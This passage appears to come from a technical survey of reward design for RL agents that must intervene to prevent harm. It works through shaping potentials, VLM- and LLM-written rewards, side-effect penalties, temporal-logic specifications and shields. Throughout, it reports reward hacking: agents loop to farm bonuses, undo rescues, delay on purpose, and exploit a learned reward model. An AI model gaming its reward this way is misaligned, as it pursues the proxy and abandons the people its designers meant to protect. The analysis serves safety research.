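Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the two kinds of distance in an experiment with 160 training runs. The agent had to cross a 9 by 9 grid from one corner to the other within 324 steps. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocked its path. In the other, the obstacle was a line of lava with a single gap, and stepping into the lava ended the episode without reward. The agent had no memory and saw only a window of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells around it. It learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar fixed their main comparisons in advance.

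Both potentials were negative distances, scaled to −1 at the start. In the table, success is the average success rate over all of training, and deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Task and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Walking-distance potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7: success | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 by 5: success | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
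| Wall, 7 by 7: success | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 by 5: success | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Lava, 7 by 7: deaths | 23% | 53% | 29% |
| Lava, 5 by 5: deaths | 19% | 58% | 43% |

On the lava task, shaping with the walking distance helped a lot, although with the larger view its advantage over the task reward alone was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0499). Without shaping, the agent failed mostly by running out of time before it found the gap, and reducing the walking distance takes it straight through that gap. Shaping with the straight-line distance did not help.

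The early deaths have the same cause as the reward of 6 for a drowning. Because the potentials are negative and terminal states have a potential of 0, the agent earns a positive shaping reward for stepping into lava. Halfway along the path, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The agent has to learn that it gives up more reward by dying than it gains. In a simulator the extra deaths only waste training time, but they would be unacceptable from a robot that learns on a real beach.

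On the wall task with the small view, shaping made learning less reliable. Three of the ten runs shaped with the walking distance never learned the task and went in loops until time ran out, while all ten runs without shaping learned it. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected more total reward before discounting (2.51 to 2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). The small reward that a negative potential gives for standing still seemed the obvious cause, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed. They suspect, but did not test, that an agent with a small view can't predict a potential calculated from the whole map, or that the automatic rescaling of rewards during training contributes.

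They also trained 20 agents with a bonus for getting closer and no penalty for moving away, like the cyclist's. None of them learned either task. So the exact form of the shaping reward matters, but the right form didn't guarantee success. The proof compares complete policies by their discounted returns and gives no limit on how long a learner needs to find the best one. Three million steps were not enough for some of the agents on a grid of 81 cells.

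### Potentials from a vision-language model

For many tasks, nobody can write down a distance to the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, obtain the potential from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. They give it two images from the agent's training and a short description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to the goal. They then train a second network on many such answers to score each image. They map the score to between 0 and 0.9, to keep it below the goal reward of 1, and use it as the potential, which they set to 0 at terminal states.

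The potential changes during training as new answers come in. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee still holds if each step uses the new potential for the state it enters and the old one for the state it leaves, so that the terms still cancel. Müller and Kudenko instead recalculate the shaping rewards of all stored steps after every update.

The experiments covered seven tasks with simulated robot arms, such as pressing a button or opening a microwave, with five runs each. The models were small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and often picked the wrong image. They were right for 75% of pairs on the microwave task, 59% on the button task and 48% on a drawer task, where always naming the same image would have scored 49.5%. Agents with the learned potential still did better than agents with only the task reward on all seven tasks, though the gain was slight on the drawer task and a door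 task. On the button task, they also learned faster than agents with a reward designed by hand.

The comparison with an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, is more informative for safety. RL-VLM-F also learns a score from a vision-language model, but adds it directly to the task reward. On two of the five tasks in the main comparison, this worked about as well as using the score as a potential. On the other three, it interfered with learning a good policy, because mistakes in the model's answers became part of what the agent was trying to maximise. A mistaken score used as a potential can slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

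Müller and Kudenko replaced the model on the door task with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents at each setting. The potential sped up learning when at least 60% of the answers were right. When fewer than half were right, the agents were slow at first, but they still learned the task even when every answer was wrong. But in this task, the robot has 500 steps and nothing bad happens in the meantime. For a rescue, the images may be the harder problem, because a single picture can show how far the robot is from a swimmer but probably not how long the swimmer can hold out.

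### When inactivity is already the best policy

The guarantee also holds when the best policy under the original reward is a bad one. With a penalty of 0.2 per move in the corridor, the best possible rescue returned about −0.227, while inactivity returned 0. Adding the shaping rewards for Φ = −d raises these returns to 5.773 and 6, and adding those for Φ = 10 − d lowers them to −4.227 and −4. Inactivity still returns about 0.227 more in both cases, as it would with any other potential. Likewise, if a delivery ends the episode and the rescue is worth less than 1.09 parcels, no potential will make the agent turn towards the water first.

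Shaping can hide this problem for a while. With Φ = 10 − d and the movement penalty, a step closer from the starting cell earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while standing still earns −0.4. Early in training the agent may therefore set off towards the person. As its estimates improve, it learns that the trip earns less overall than staying put, and it stops going. A designer who watched only the first few hundred episodes could easily conclude that the reward works.

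To make the rescue the best policy, the designer has to change the original reward or add one that doesn't cancel out over the episode, such as a one-time bonus for reaching the water. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which policy gets the most reward.

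## Adding bonuses and penalties that can change the best policy

Bonuses and penalties for particular events can make rescuing the best policy in a task where doing nothing was best before. They are easier to write than a potential function, because the designer only has to choose an event and a number. But there is no theorem for predicting the best policy afterwards, so the designer has to check it again after every addition.

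### Milestone bonuses

Suppose that each step closer to the person earns a bonus of b, and a step away costs nothing. An agent one cell from the person can finish the rescue and earn 1 + b. It can also step back, step forward again for another bonus, and then finish, which returns 0.9b + 0.81(1 + b). The detour returns more if b is above 0.19/0.71, or about 0.27. In the corridor, the agent then has time for two detours and pulls the person out on step 10, the last possible moment. Without a deadline, it would go back and forth forever. Without discounting, any positive bonus would make the detour return more.

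The loop disappears if the agent can earn the bonus only once per episode, for example the first time it reaches the water's edge. Suppose the edge is halfway along the corridor, three steps from the start, and each move carries a penalty of 0.2, which made inactivity the best policy without the bonus. With a one-time bonus of B, walking straight to the person returns 0.81B − 0.347. If B is above about 0.43, the rescue becomes the best policy, as the designer wanted.

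A one-time bonus can also make an agent stop partway to a rescue. If each move carries a penalty of 0.35, the penalties for the last three moves exceed the rescue's value from the water's edge. A larger bonus at the edge can't change that, because the agent has already collected it. With a bonus of 2, the best policy is to stop at the edge and let the person drown, which returns 0.67, compared with 0.57 for completing the rescue.

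The bonus can also make the agent take an unnecessary detour. Suppose the agent earns B on step 4 for picking up a lifebuoy it doesn't need, and this delays the rescue from step 6 to step 8. The detour has the higher return if B is above about 0.15. In the corridor, the person survives the delay, but if the deadline were step 7, a large enough bonus would make the agent fetch the lifebuoy and arrive too late.

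Alcaraz's (2026) thesis on agents that follow norms, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses a one-time bonus. A taxi moves around a 10 by 10 grid, collects a passenger and receives a reward of 100 for reaching a building with the passenger. In the first version of the task, each step carries a penalty of 1, or 0.5 if the taxi drives fast. Speeding is against the rules, except in the evening with a passenger on board, when the taxi counts as late.

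In the second version, Alcaraz removed the time penalty for steps without a passenger. To help the agent still learn the desired behaviour, he added a bonus of 50 for picking up a passenger, or 45 if the passenger had to walk to a parking spot. After 2 million training steps, the agent reached a total reward of 140.5, the highest possible without breaking a rule. However, it waited until evening, when it was allowed to drive fast, instead of hurrying to the passenger.

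The total of 140.5 fits 45 for the pick-up plus 100 for the delivery, minus 0.5 for each of nine fast steps. Nine slow steps would have given 136, so the agent seems to have made the passenger wait in order to gain 4.5. The time penalty had given the agent a reason to hurry. The pick-up bonus did not replace that incentive, because apart from a slight discount it is worth the same at any time. In a rescue task, the same change could teach an agent to wait for a more convenient moment.

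The bonus also misled the agent for a while. The agent first found the passenger on the road, where stopping was against the rules, and had to unlearn picking up that passenger before it found the one at the parking spot. Alcaraz did not train an agent on the second version without the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show how much the bonus helped.

### Bonuses written by a language model

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reward function, in the form of a short program, from a description of each task, then trained agents on that reward with PPO, using ten random seeds per task. In one condition, the model wrote the reward once. In another, it could revise the reward up to three times, after trial runs of 500 episodes. The table gives success rates over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes for four of the grid tasks.

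| Task | Task reward only | Model, one attempt | Model, with revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The added rewards helped on the first two tasks, where the agent has to find a key and open a door before it can finish. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent only has to find its way to the goal, it did best with the task reward alone.

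One of the rewards for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting the bonus on almost every step, and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The researchers call this *reward flooding*. With γ = 0.99, an endless forward walk would be worth 0.02/0.01 = 2, about twice the task's maximum reward for reaching the goal.

During revision, an automatic check warned the model if the average reward in a trial run was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. This check would also be easy to run on a rescue task, because it compares the reward an agent earns with how often it does what the designer wanted. But it can give false alarms, since an agent that has just learned to reach a milestone can trigger it as easily as one that walks in circles. When the researchers switched the check off in a small rerun with three seeds, success on KeyCorridor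 rose from 71% to 100%.

The reason the revisions helped is less clear. When the model received only the numbers from the trial run, with no description of common mistakes, KeyCorridor agents succeeded 11.5% of the time. With a fixed list of common mistakes but no diagnosis of the particular run, they succeeded 70.7% of the time, so most of the gain seems to come from the list. In a stricter comparison, three language models had the list from the start on two tasks. None of the six differences between revising and not revising was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

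### Penalties for the harm itself

With only a completion reward, an episode earns 0 both when somebody drowns and when nobody was ever in danger. Subtracting 1 for a death distinguishes these two episodes, but it does not distinguish a failed attempt from no attempt. The person drowns on step 10 in both cases, so the discounted penalty is 0.387 either way.

The death penalty does make attempts more worthwhile, though. In the earlier example with a movement penalty of 0.05, trying immediately was better than standing still only if the chance of success was above 0.40. With the death penalty, a success still returns 0.356, but a failed attempt now returns −0.621 and inactivity returns −0.387, so the required chance falls to about 0.24.

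The penalty for the person's death can also make the agent delay. With a penalty of 0.2 per move, walking straight to the person returns −0.347, which is now better than the −0.387 for inactivity. But waiting four steps first still returns −0.227, so the best policy is to stand still until the last moment and then set off. A single unexpected obstacle would then make the agent arrive too late to save the person.

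The penalty comes on step 10, too late to guide an agent that has never completed a rescue. An untrained agent receives it in nearly every episode, whichever way it walks. The penalty helps a little with exploration, because the actions the agent has tried eventually look worse than the ones it hasn't.

A penalty for each step the person spends in danger applies from the first step. Let k be the penalty for each step that ends with the person alive in the water. The danger penalties then total 4.095k for a direct rescue in the corridor and 6.126k for inactivity. With the same penalty of 0.2 per move, the rescue is better than inactivity if k is above about 0.171. Waiting is no longer attractive either, because each idle step adds another danger penalty. This makes the danger penalty a better remedy for delay than a penalty for the person's death. But it still gives no information about which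 way to go, because it is the same for a step in either direction until the person is out of the water.

The charge becomes dangerous if it stops when the person dies and the agent can influence how soon that happens. Suppose a swimmer will drown on step 5 unless the agent throws a float, which would keep them alive in the water until the agent reaches them on step 20. With the long rescue, the charges total 8.649k and the agent earns a discounted completion reward of 0.135. With the early death, the charges total only 3.439k. If k is above about 0.026, the best policy is not to throw the float.

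This can't happen in the original corridor, because every successful rescue ends before the person would have drowned. It can happen when the agent can prolong a dangerous situation before resolving it, as a medical robot does when it stabilises a patient. The remedy is to make the penalty for a death at least as large as the total discounted penalty for staying in danger forever, which is k/(1 − γ), or 10k here. The early death then incurs a total penalty of 3.439k + 0.656 × 10k = 10k, which is more than the total for any rescue, however long.

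Agents have found this kind of escape in practice. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) cites a video game agent from 2018 that deliberately died before a level in which points were harder to score at first. The agent ended its own life in the game rather than someone else's, but the reason was the same: ending the current situation early was worth more than getting through the difficult part.

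### Rewards learned from people

A designer can also derive the bonuses and penalties from human behaviour. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from the assumption that most of what people do is ethical, whatever goal they are pursuing. Their method, *ethics shaping*, estimates from recorded behaviour how likely a person is to take each action in each state. It then compares this with the agent's own probability:

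- If people almost never take an action, and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a penalty.
- If people usually take an action, and the agent is less likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a bonus.
- In all other cases, the reward stays as it was.

The size of the bonus or penalty grows with the difference between the two policies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. The bonus is more interesting than the penalty for safety interventions because it addresses things the agent should do but doesn't. In one of Wu and Lin's examples, a robot passes an injured person without helping because it is minimising its travel time.

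In Wu and Lin's first experiment, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 room to fetch some milk. It earns 20 for the milk and loses 1 on every other step. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby if it enters that baby's cell, but hurts a quiet one. The task reward doesn't account for either effect, and 48,620 routes are equally short. With ethics shaping, the agent learned to comfort more babies and hurt fewer, and it took about as long to learn the task as without it. It also comforted more babies than the people it learned from did. Wu and Lin attribute this to learned values spreading back along a route, which lets the agent plan for babies still some distance away.

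These people were simulated. They walked at random, except that they followed the two rules about babies with probability 0.95. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can learn a rule in the data, but it doesn't show that real human data contain such rules. Wu and Lin also tested the method on a simulated road, in two tasks called *Driving and Avoiding* and *Driving and Rescuing*. In the avoiding task, the car has to steer around injured cats lying in its lane. The rescuing task is about helping.

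The assumption would be less reliable in real emergencies. Suppose most people who see someone drowning stay on the shore and call for help, and only 2% swim out. If the threshold for "almost never" is 5%, a robot that swims out receives a penalty, even though it may swim far better than the bystanders. Emergencies are also rare, so general recordings of people walking and shopping may contain none.

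The bonus also shrinks as the agent becomes more like the people in the data. That makes an endless loop less likely, but the reward then changes during training, and there is no proof of which policy the agent will end up with.

Later work often states the moral goal explicitly instead. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, lists several papers that treat it as a separate objective, including the ethical embedding paper described earlier. Other methods still learn norms from observation. Alcaraz discusses a method by Scheutz and Little that infers obligations from what people do, and objects that the data may include people who break the rules. He adds that such a method can't distinguish a norm from something people do for convenience, such as taking the lift to the tenth floor instead of the stairs.

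**Human feedback.** People can also judge the agent's behaviour directly. In a common method, they compare short clips of the agent, and a neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict which clip they will prefer. The agent then trains on these predictions. Turner and colleagues mention a case from 2017 in which an agent exploited such a model by hitting a Pong ball back and forth indefinitely without ever winning a point. Each part of the rally presumably looked like good play.

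A robot that swims in circles around a drowning person could get good scores for the same reason, especially if the people had seen many clips of robots approaching and few of completed rescues. One precaution is to use the learned score as a potential, as Müller and Kudenko did, so that errors in the score can't change the best policy.

A more recent method uses the moment at which a person steps in. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, trained a robot arm on tasks such as inserting a peg or routing a cable. A human operator took control whenever the arm's motion seemed likely to end in failure or damage. The steps just before the takeover then received a penalty, which was largest on the last step and smaller on each earlier one:

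new reward i steps before the last autonomous step = old reward − λρⁱ

Here λ is the largest penalty and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an operator takes over a robot that has been idle in the corridor for four steps, with λ at 0.1, ρ at 0.5 and a window of three steps. The fourth idle step receives a penalty of 0.1, the third 0.05 and the second 0.025. The agent gets this feedback about standing still six steps before the person would have drowned.

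With 20 demonstrations and ten minutes of training on the real robot, the method outperformed the two main alternatives on all five tasks. One of those alternatives learned without human help. The penalties made training considerably more efficient, although copying the operator's corrections mattered more for the final result. Iavorskaia and colleagues apply the penalty only to the first few takeovers in an episode, because otherwise an episode with many takeovers could have a lower return than one where the robot achieves nothing. Using the method on a rescue robot also requires an operator who is watching and recognises the emergency in time.

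### Side-effect penalties

A designer who adds a penalty for side effects usually has a different danger in mind, such as a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room. Because nobody can list everything that the robot should leave alone, the penalty applies to change in general:

reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The function d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets the weight on this distance. The most obvious baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. But in a safety intervention task, doing nothing leads to the harm, so a successful rescue is a deviation from the baseline.

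Suppose the corridor episode continues for 100 steps. The penalty is 0.2 on every step when the person is alive but would be dead in the baseline. There is no other penalty, and a person who falls in again drowns ten steps later. The agent has three main options:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Never move | 0 |
| Rescue the person on step 6 and leave them alone | −0.184 |
| Rescue the person on step 6 and push them back in on step 7 | 0.186 |

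The agent receives the completion reward on step 6 and keeps it whatever happens next. From step 10 onwards, the agent loses 0.2 for each step that the person is alive, so the penalties stop when the person drowns on step 17. The best policy is therefore to collect the reward for the rescue and then undo the rescue.

#### The vase on the conveyor belt

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The hidden performance function reflects whether the vase survives. The experiment produced an agent that took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

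They compared several measures of change. *Unreachability* measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* measures the average loss, compared with the baseline, in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. *Attainable utility* measures how much the agent's ability to earn reward has changed across a set of other reward functions. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β and kept the best-performing one, so the failures are not simply the result of a badly chosen weight.

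Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means it rescued the vase and then left it alone. With the inaction baseline and discounted versions of unreachability and relative reachability, the score was 0, averaged over 20 seeds. Every version that penalised gains as well as losses also led to offsetting. The exceptions were undiscounted versions that penalised only losses. Under these, an agent that has taken the vase off the belt receives no penalty, because it can still put the vase back and so has lost no options.

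The starting state is another possible baseline. All the agents that used it rescued the vase, because the vase was intact at the start. But it failed in a similar environment, where the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer and the agent only has to walk to a goal. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

The two environments are almost the same. In each, something on a belt is about to change irreversibly and the agent can prevent it. The desired behaviour differs only because people want the vase to survive and the customer to eat. A general measure of change doesn't capture these preferences, so the task reward, not a side-effect penalty, has to determine whether the agent should intervene.

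*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) makes this explicit. It defines *interference* as departing from the default course of action for any purpose other than the current task. Doing nothing may have bad outcomes, but the paper does not count them as side effects because the agent did not cause them. By this definition, a delivery robot that stops to pull a stranger out of the water is interfering, unless its task reward includes rescues. The definition suits a robot that should leave other people's sushi alone, but it makes inactivity the default in the situations this kind of training is meant for.

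#### Comparing with inaction at every step

The usual remedy for offsetting is the *stepwise inaction baseline*. After each action, it compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that step. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens. Afterwards, doing nothing leaves the person safe on the shore, so pushing them back in would be a new deviation with its own penalty. If the one-time penalty in the corridor is 0.2, a rescue on step 6 returns 0.472, and undoing it lowers the return.

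Krakovna and colleagues found that every measure of change they tried rescued the vase and left it alone with this baseline. Turner and colleagues, who introduced the baseline, obtained similar results with their own method, *attainable utility preservation*. It gives the agent the reward

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|. Each Qᵢ is the action value for one of a set of auxiliary rewards, which Turner and colleagues drew at random, and Scale(s) is the sum of the values for doing nothing. The agent therefore pays for any action that changes what it could achieve for other purposes.

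One of their tests repeats the vase rescue, with a reward of 1 for moving the vase out of danger. In another, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should walk to its goal without blocking the pallet. The table shows which agents did what the designers wanted.

| Agent | Baseline | Rescues the vase for good | Leaves the pallet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side-effect penalty | none | yes | yes |
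| Attainable utility preservation | stepwise inaction | yes | yes |
| The same, with another baseline | inaction | no | yes |
| The same, with another baseline | starting state | yes | no |
| Relative reachability | inaction | no | yes |

The agent without a penalty passes both tests, so the penalty itself causes the agent to undo the rescue. The reason for having a penalty is that the agent without one failed other tests, in which it pushed a crate into a corner and bumped into a person.

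Even with the stepwise baseline, the penalty can prevent a rescue from starting. Turner and colleagues found that when λ was above 1, agents never entered a goal cell that ended the episode. Once the episode is over, the agent can't earn auxiliary reward, so the penalty equals the scale and the reward for the goal falls from 1 to 1 − λ. The reward for a rescue that ends the episode would fall by the same amount. With their default λ of 0.67, the completion reward in the corridor would be worth 0.33. Subtracting 0.05 per move, which was harmless before, would then make inactivity the best policy.

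#### Harm that the agent has started

The stepwise baseline has another weakness that matters for interventions, which is that it gives an agent no reason to prevent an accident it has already set in motion. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The method penalizes the agent for the future damage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, however, the default outcome is a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Similarly, a robot that has bumped somebody into the water would have no reason to rescue them.

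Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the beginning of the episode. The vase is intact in that baseline, so the agent keeps an incentive to close the door. Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but only those that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. In the sushi environment, an agent rewarded for all future tasks took the sushi in every episode, while one with the baseline never did. With a neural network approximation that works in larger environments, the two agents interfered an average of 0.64 and 0.05 times per episode, respectively.

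Their experiments did not include the vase on the conveyor belt, where a baseline from the beginning of the episode had caused offsetting. In deterministic environments, the new method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so an agent trained with it would probably undo the rescue there as well. A baseline that starts at the beginning of the episode gives the agent a reason to correct its own mistakes, but also a reason to undo its rescues. Restarting the baseline at every step removes both reasons.

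The task reward can resolve this. In the corridor example, undoing the rescue was attractive because the agent was rewarded for a single event and lost nothing when the person died later. A penalty for every death, whenever it occurs, removes that advantage if it exceeds 0.2/(1 − γ), or 2, the total discounted side-effect penalty that the agent avoids by letting the person die. With a penalty this large, a lasting rescue also returns more than never moving.

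A smaller β would help too, but it is hard to choose in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight while the agent operates, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. For a rescue robot, this guarantee would be useful only if those outcomes include deaths the robot could have prevented, because a robot that never moves would satisfy a guarantee limited to damage it caused.

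Measures of side effects used in testing can have the same bias. In SafeLife, a benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, the score compares the board the agent leaves behind with the board as it would have been without the agent. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* that destroying all the existing life cells gives a score of 1, while causing more to grow can give a worse score, above 1.

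## Writing the duty to intervene as a formal specification

Bonuses and penalties are added together, so an agent may let somebody drown if it gets enough reward elsewhere. A formal specification instead classifies each episode as acceptable or unacceptable. For the lifeguard robot, the designer might begin with "nobody is ever pushed in" and "whoever falls in is eventually rescued".

*Linear temporal logic* is a language for writing such sentences as formulas. The designer picks some basic statements that are either true or false on each step, here *pushed*, *fallen* and *rescued*, and combines them with symbols for logic and time. The symbol ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", □ means "on every step from now on", ◇ means "now or on some later step", and X means "on the next step". For a single person, the two sentences become:

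□ ¬pushed

□ (fallen → ◇ rescued)

### Safety and liveness

The first formula is a *safety property*. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) defines this as a property for which every violating episode has a *bad prefix*, a finite sequence of opening steps after which every continuation violates the property. If the agent pushes somebody in on step 7, the first seven steps are a bad prefix, however well the agent behaves afterwards.

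The second formula is a *liveness property*, which means that any finite sequence of steps can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. After 10 idle steps, or 10,000, a rescue on the next step would fulfil the duty. Only an agent that waits forever violates the formula, so nobody can observe a violation in finite time. In practice, rescue becomes impossible once the person drowns, but the formula doesn't include this deadline.

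A program that watches for violations can therefore enforce the first sentence, but it has no violation to react to in the second. Dargasz divides the bridge agent's duties the same way, using a shield to prevent pushing and a learned network to handle rescues.

### Adding the deadline

A deadline turns the second sentence into a safety property:

□ (fallen → ◇≤10 rescued)

The symbol ◇≤10 means "within ten steps". Ten steps without a rescue are now a bad prefix, so an idle agent violates the formula at a specific step.

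An automaton with 12 states can detect this moment for one person. One state means "no emergency", ten count down the remaining steps, and one means "failed". Each person has a separate deadline, so tracking two people takes up to 144 combined states and tracking four takes up to 20,736.

If the designer writes "no longer in the water" instead of "rescued", a drowning can fulfil the duty, just as it earns the reward when Dargasz's formula is read literally.

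The designer could instead write □ ¬drowned, "nobody ever drowns", which is also a safety property and doesn't require knowing the deadline. But like a penalty for deaths, it gives the agent no reason to help somebody who can't drown.

Formulas are easy to get wrong even for specialists. One of the test tasks in *RECREG* requires an agent that has stepped on a B cell to reach an M cell and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. The printed formula is

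B → ◇≤10 (M → X M)

The part in brackets is an if-then statement, which is true on any step when the agent isn't on an M cell. Standing still on B therefore satisfies the formula at once. Replacing the inner arrow with "and" would give roughly the meaning described in the text. The experiments probably used the intended version, since the paper reports an automaton with 22 states. That fits ten countdown steps with two states each (on an M cell or not), plus one state for "no duty" and one for "failed".

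### A reward machine for the corridor

A formula separates good episodes from bad ones, but a learning agent still needs numbers. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and pays rewards when the stage changes. The corridor needs four stages:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency | Somebody falls in | Emergency | 0 |
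| Emergency | The agent completes the rescue | Rescued | 1 |
| Emergency | The person drowns | Failed | 0 |

In all other cases the stage stays the same and the reward is 0. This is the usual completion reward, but the machine makes its conditions explicit. The agent earns nothing for a person standing on the shore unless that person was in the water before, and a drowning leads to a different stage from a rescue. The agent observes the current stage as part of the state, so it doesn't have to remember earlier events.

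The machine also brings back the incentive to manufacture emergencies. An episode in which nobody falls in satisfies the formula just as well as one with a rescue, but the machine gives more reward to the episode with the rescue.

A program can calculate potentials from the machine automatically, using a method that Goodall and Belardinelli describe and credit to Toro Icarte and colleagues. The method applies value iteration to the machine alone, as if the agent could choose any transition. The value of a stage is the highest available sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next stage. With a discount factor of 0.9, "emergency" gets a value of 1, "no emergency" gets 0.9, and the two final stages get 0. These values serve as Φ in the usual shaping formula.

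In the corridor, the total reward for each step of the emergency is now:

- −0.1 for any step that leaves the person in the water;
- 0 for the step that completes the rescue;
- −1 for the step on which the person drowns.

The agent loses 0.1 whether it steps towards the person, steps away or stands still. All the cells of the corridor belong to the same stage, so the machine provides no information about progress along the corridor. As with Φ = 10 − d, the penalty for standing still encourages the agent to try other actions, but the agent still has to find the person by chance.

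Stages help more when the rescue has distinct parts. Suppose the agent has to fetch a rope first, and the designer splits the emergency into "without rope" (value 0.9) and "with rope" (value 1). Picking up the rope then earns 0, while every other step without it earns −0.09, so the rewards now distinguish a subgoal that had no reward of its own. The designer can also add a potential based on distance for the walks to the rope and to the person, since the sum of two potentials is also a potential.

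Value iteration also doesn't distinguish desirable events from undesirable ones. While nobody is in danger, each quiet step earns −0.09 and a fall earns 0, because the fall brings the machine closer to its only reward. The shaping can't change the best policy, but a designer should notice that the underlying reward makes an accident count as progress.

### Limiting the expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the duty separate from the reward. The agent maximises its reward subject to a limit on its expected total cost, and each violation might add a cost of 1. Many algorithms solve such problems by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and adjusting the weight until the agent stays within the limit.

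Goodall and Belardinelli object that the limit applies only on average. With a limit of 0.05, an agent could let one person in twenty drown to free time for parcels. Discounting weakens the limit further. A drowning on step 10 adds only 0.387 to the discounted cost measured from the start of the episode, so a limit of 0.05 on that cost allows such drownings in about 13% of episodes.

*Eventual discounting* addresses the second problem by leaving costs undiscounted until the first violation. A late violation then counts as much as an early one, and minimising the cost is the same as minimising the probability that a violation ever happens.

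### A shield that has to force movement

A shield checks individual actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) distinguishes a *pre-shield*, which gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, from a *post-shield*, which replaces a bad choice afterwards. Both need the *risk* of each action, which is the probability of violating the specification if the agent takes that action and then follows the safest possible policy. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above some threshold.

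In the corridor, the risk depends on the agent's slack, which is the number of steps left minus the distance to the person. The agent starts with a slack of 4. Standing still uses one step of slack, and moving away uses two. As long as some slack remains, the agent can stand still without risk. After four idle steps the slack is 0 and every action except a step towards the person has a risk of 1, so a shield that computes this risk must force the agent to take that step.

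But a shield detects this only if it looks far enough ahead. One that checks only the next step permits standing still until step 10, when an idle agent is six cells away and every action leads to a drowning. Pranger and Könighofer call a state dangerous if it has no acceptable action. In such a state, their pre-shield permits the actions with the least risk, which here means every action, because all are equally bad.

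A lookahead of five steps also fails, but with six, the shield can save an agent that idles at the starting cell. An agent that can also back away might be eight cells from the person when its slack runs out, so the shield then needs a lookahead of eight steps, and ten are always enough. In one example, Pranger and Könighofer calculate the risk over the next 15 steps, which would just cover the time that a person survives on Dargasz's bridge.

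The replacement action needs equal care. They suggest a fixed safe action, such as doing nothing or braking, as a simple choice for a post-shield. That works for a robot about to hit a wall, but in the corridor it lets the person drown. Their alternative, picking the action with the lowest risk, would start the walk in time.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, define safety as a sequence of safe sets, one for each time step, and require the agent to always be inside the current set. This definition suits deadlines well. For the corridor, the safe set after t steps would contain every cell within 10 − t steps of the person. The set shrinks towards the person as time passes, so an agent at its edge has to walk to stay inside. Jin and colleagues assume that the designer already has a controller that can keep the agent inside the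 safe sets, which for a rescue means a working rescue policy. They tested their method only on avoiding obstacles.

**Uncertain rescues.** Suppose each attempt to pull the person out succeeds 70% of the time and the agent can try again on every remaining step. If it leaves at once, it has five attempts, and the probability that the person drowns is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Each idle step removes one attempt. After two idle steps the risk is 2.7%, and after three it is 9%. With a threshold of 5%, the shield allows two idle steps and blocks the third.

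The designer could then leave the rescue out of the reward and avoid weighing it against parcels. But a shield enforces only the specification. In the earlier example with a delivery tile two steps in the other direction, an agent rewarded only for parcels would deliver first and reach the person on step 10. The shield would allow this because the rescue is certain in that example. A designer who wants a quicker rescue would need to put an earlier deadline in the formula.

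### Adding the shield before or after training

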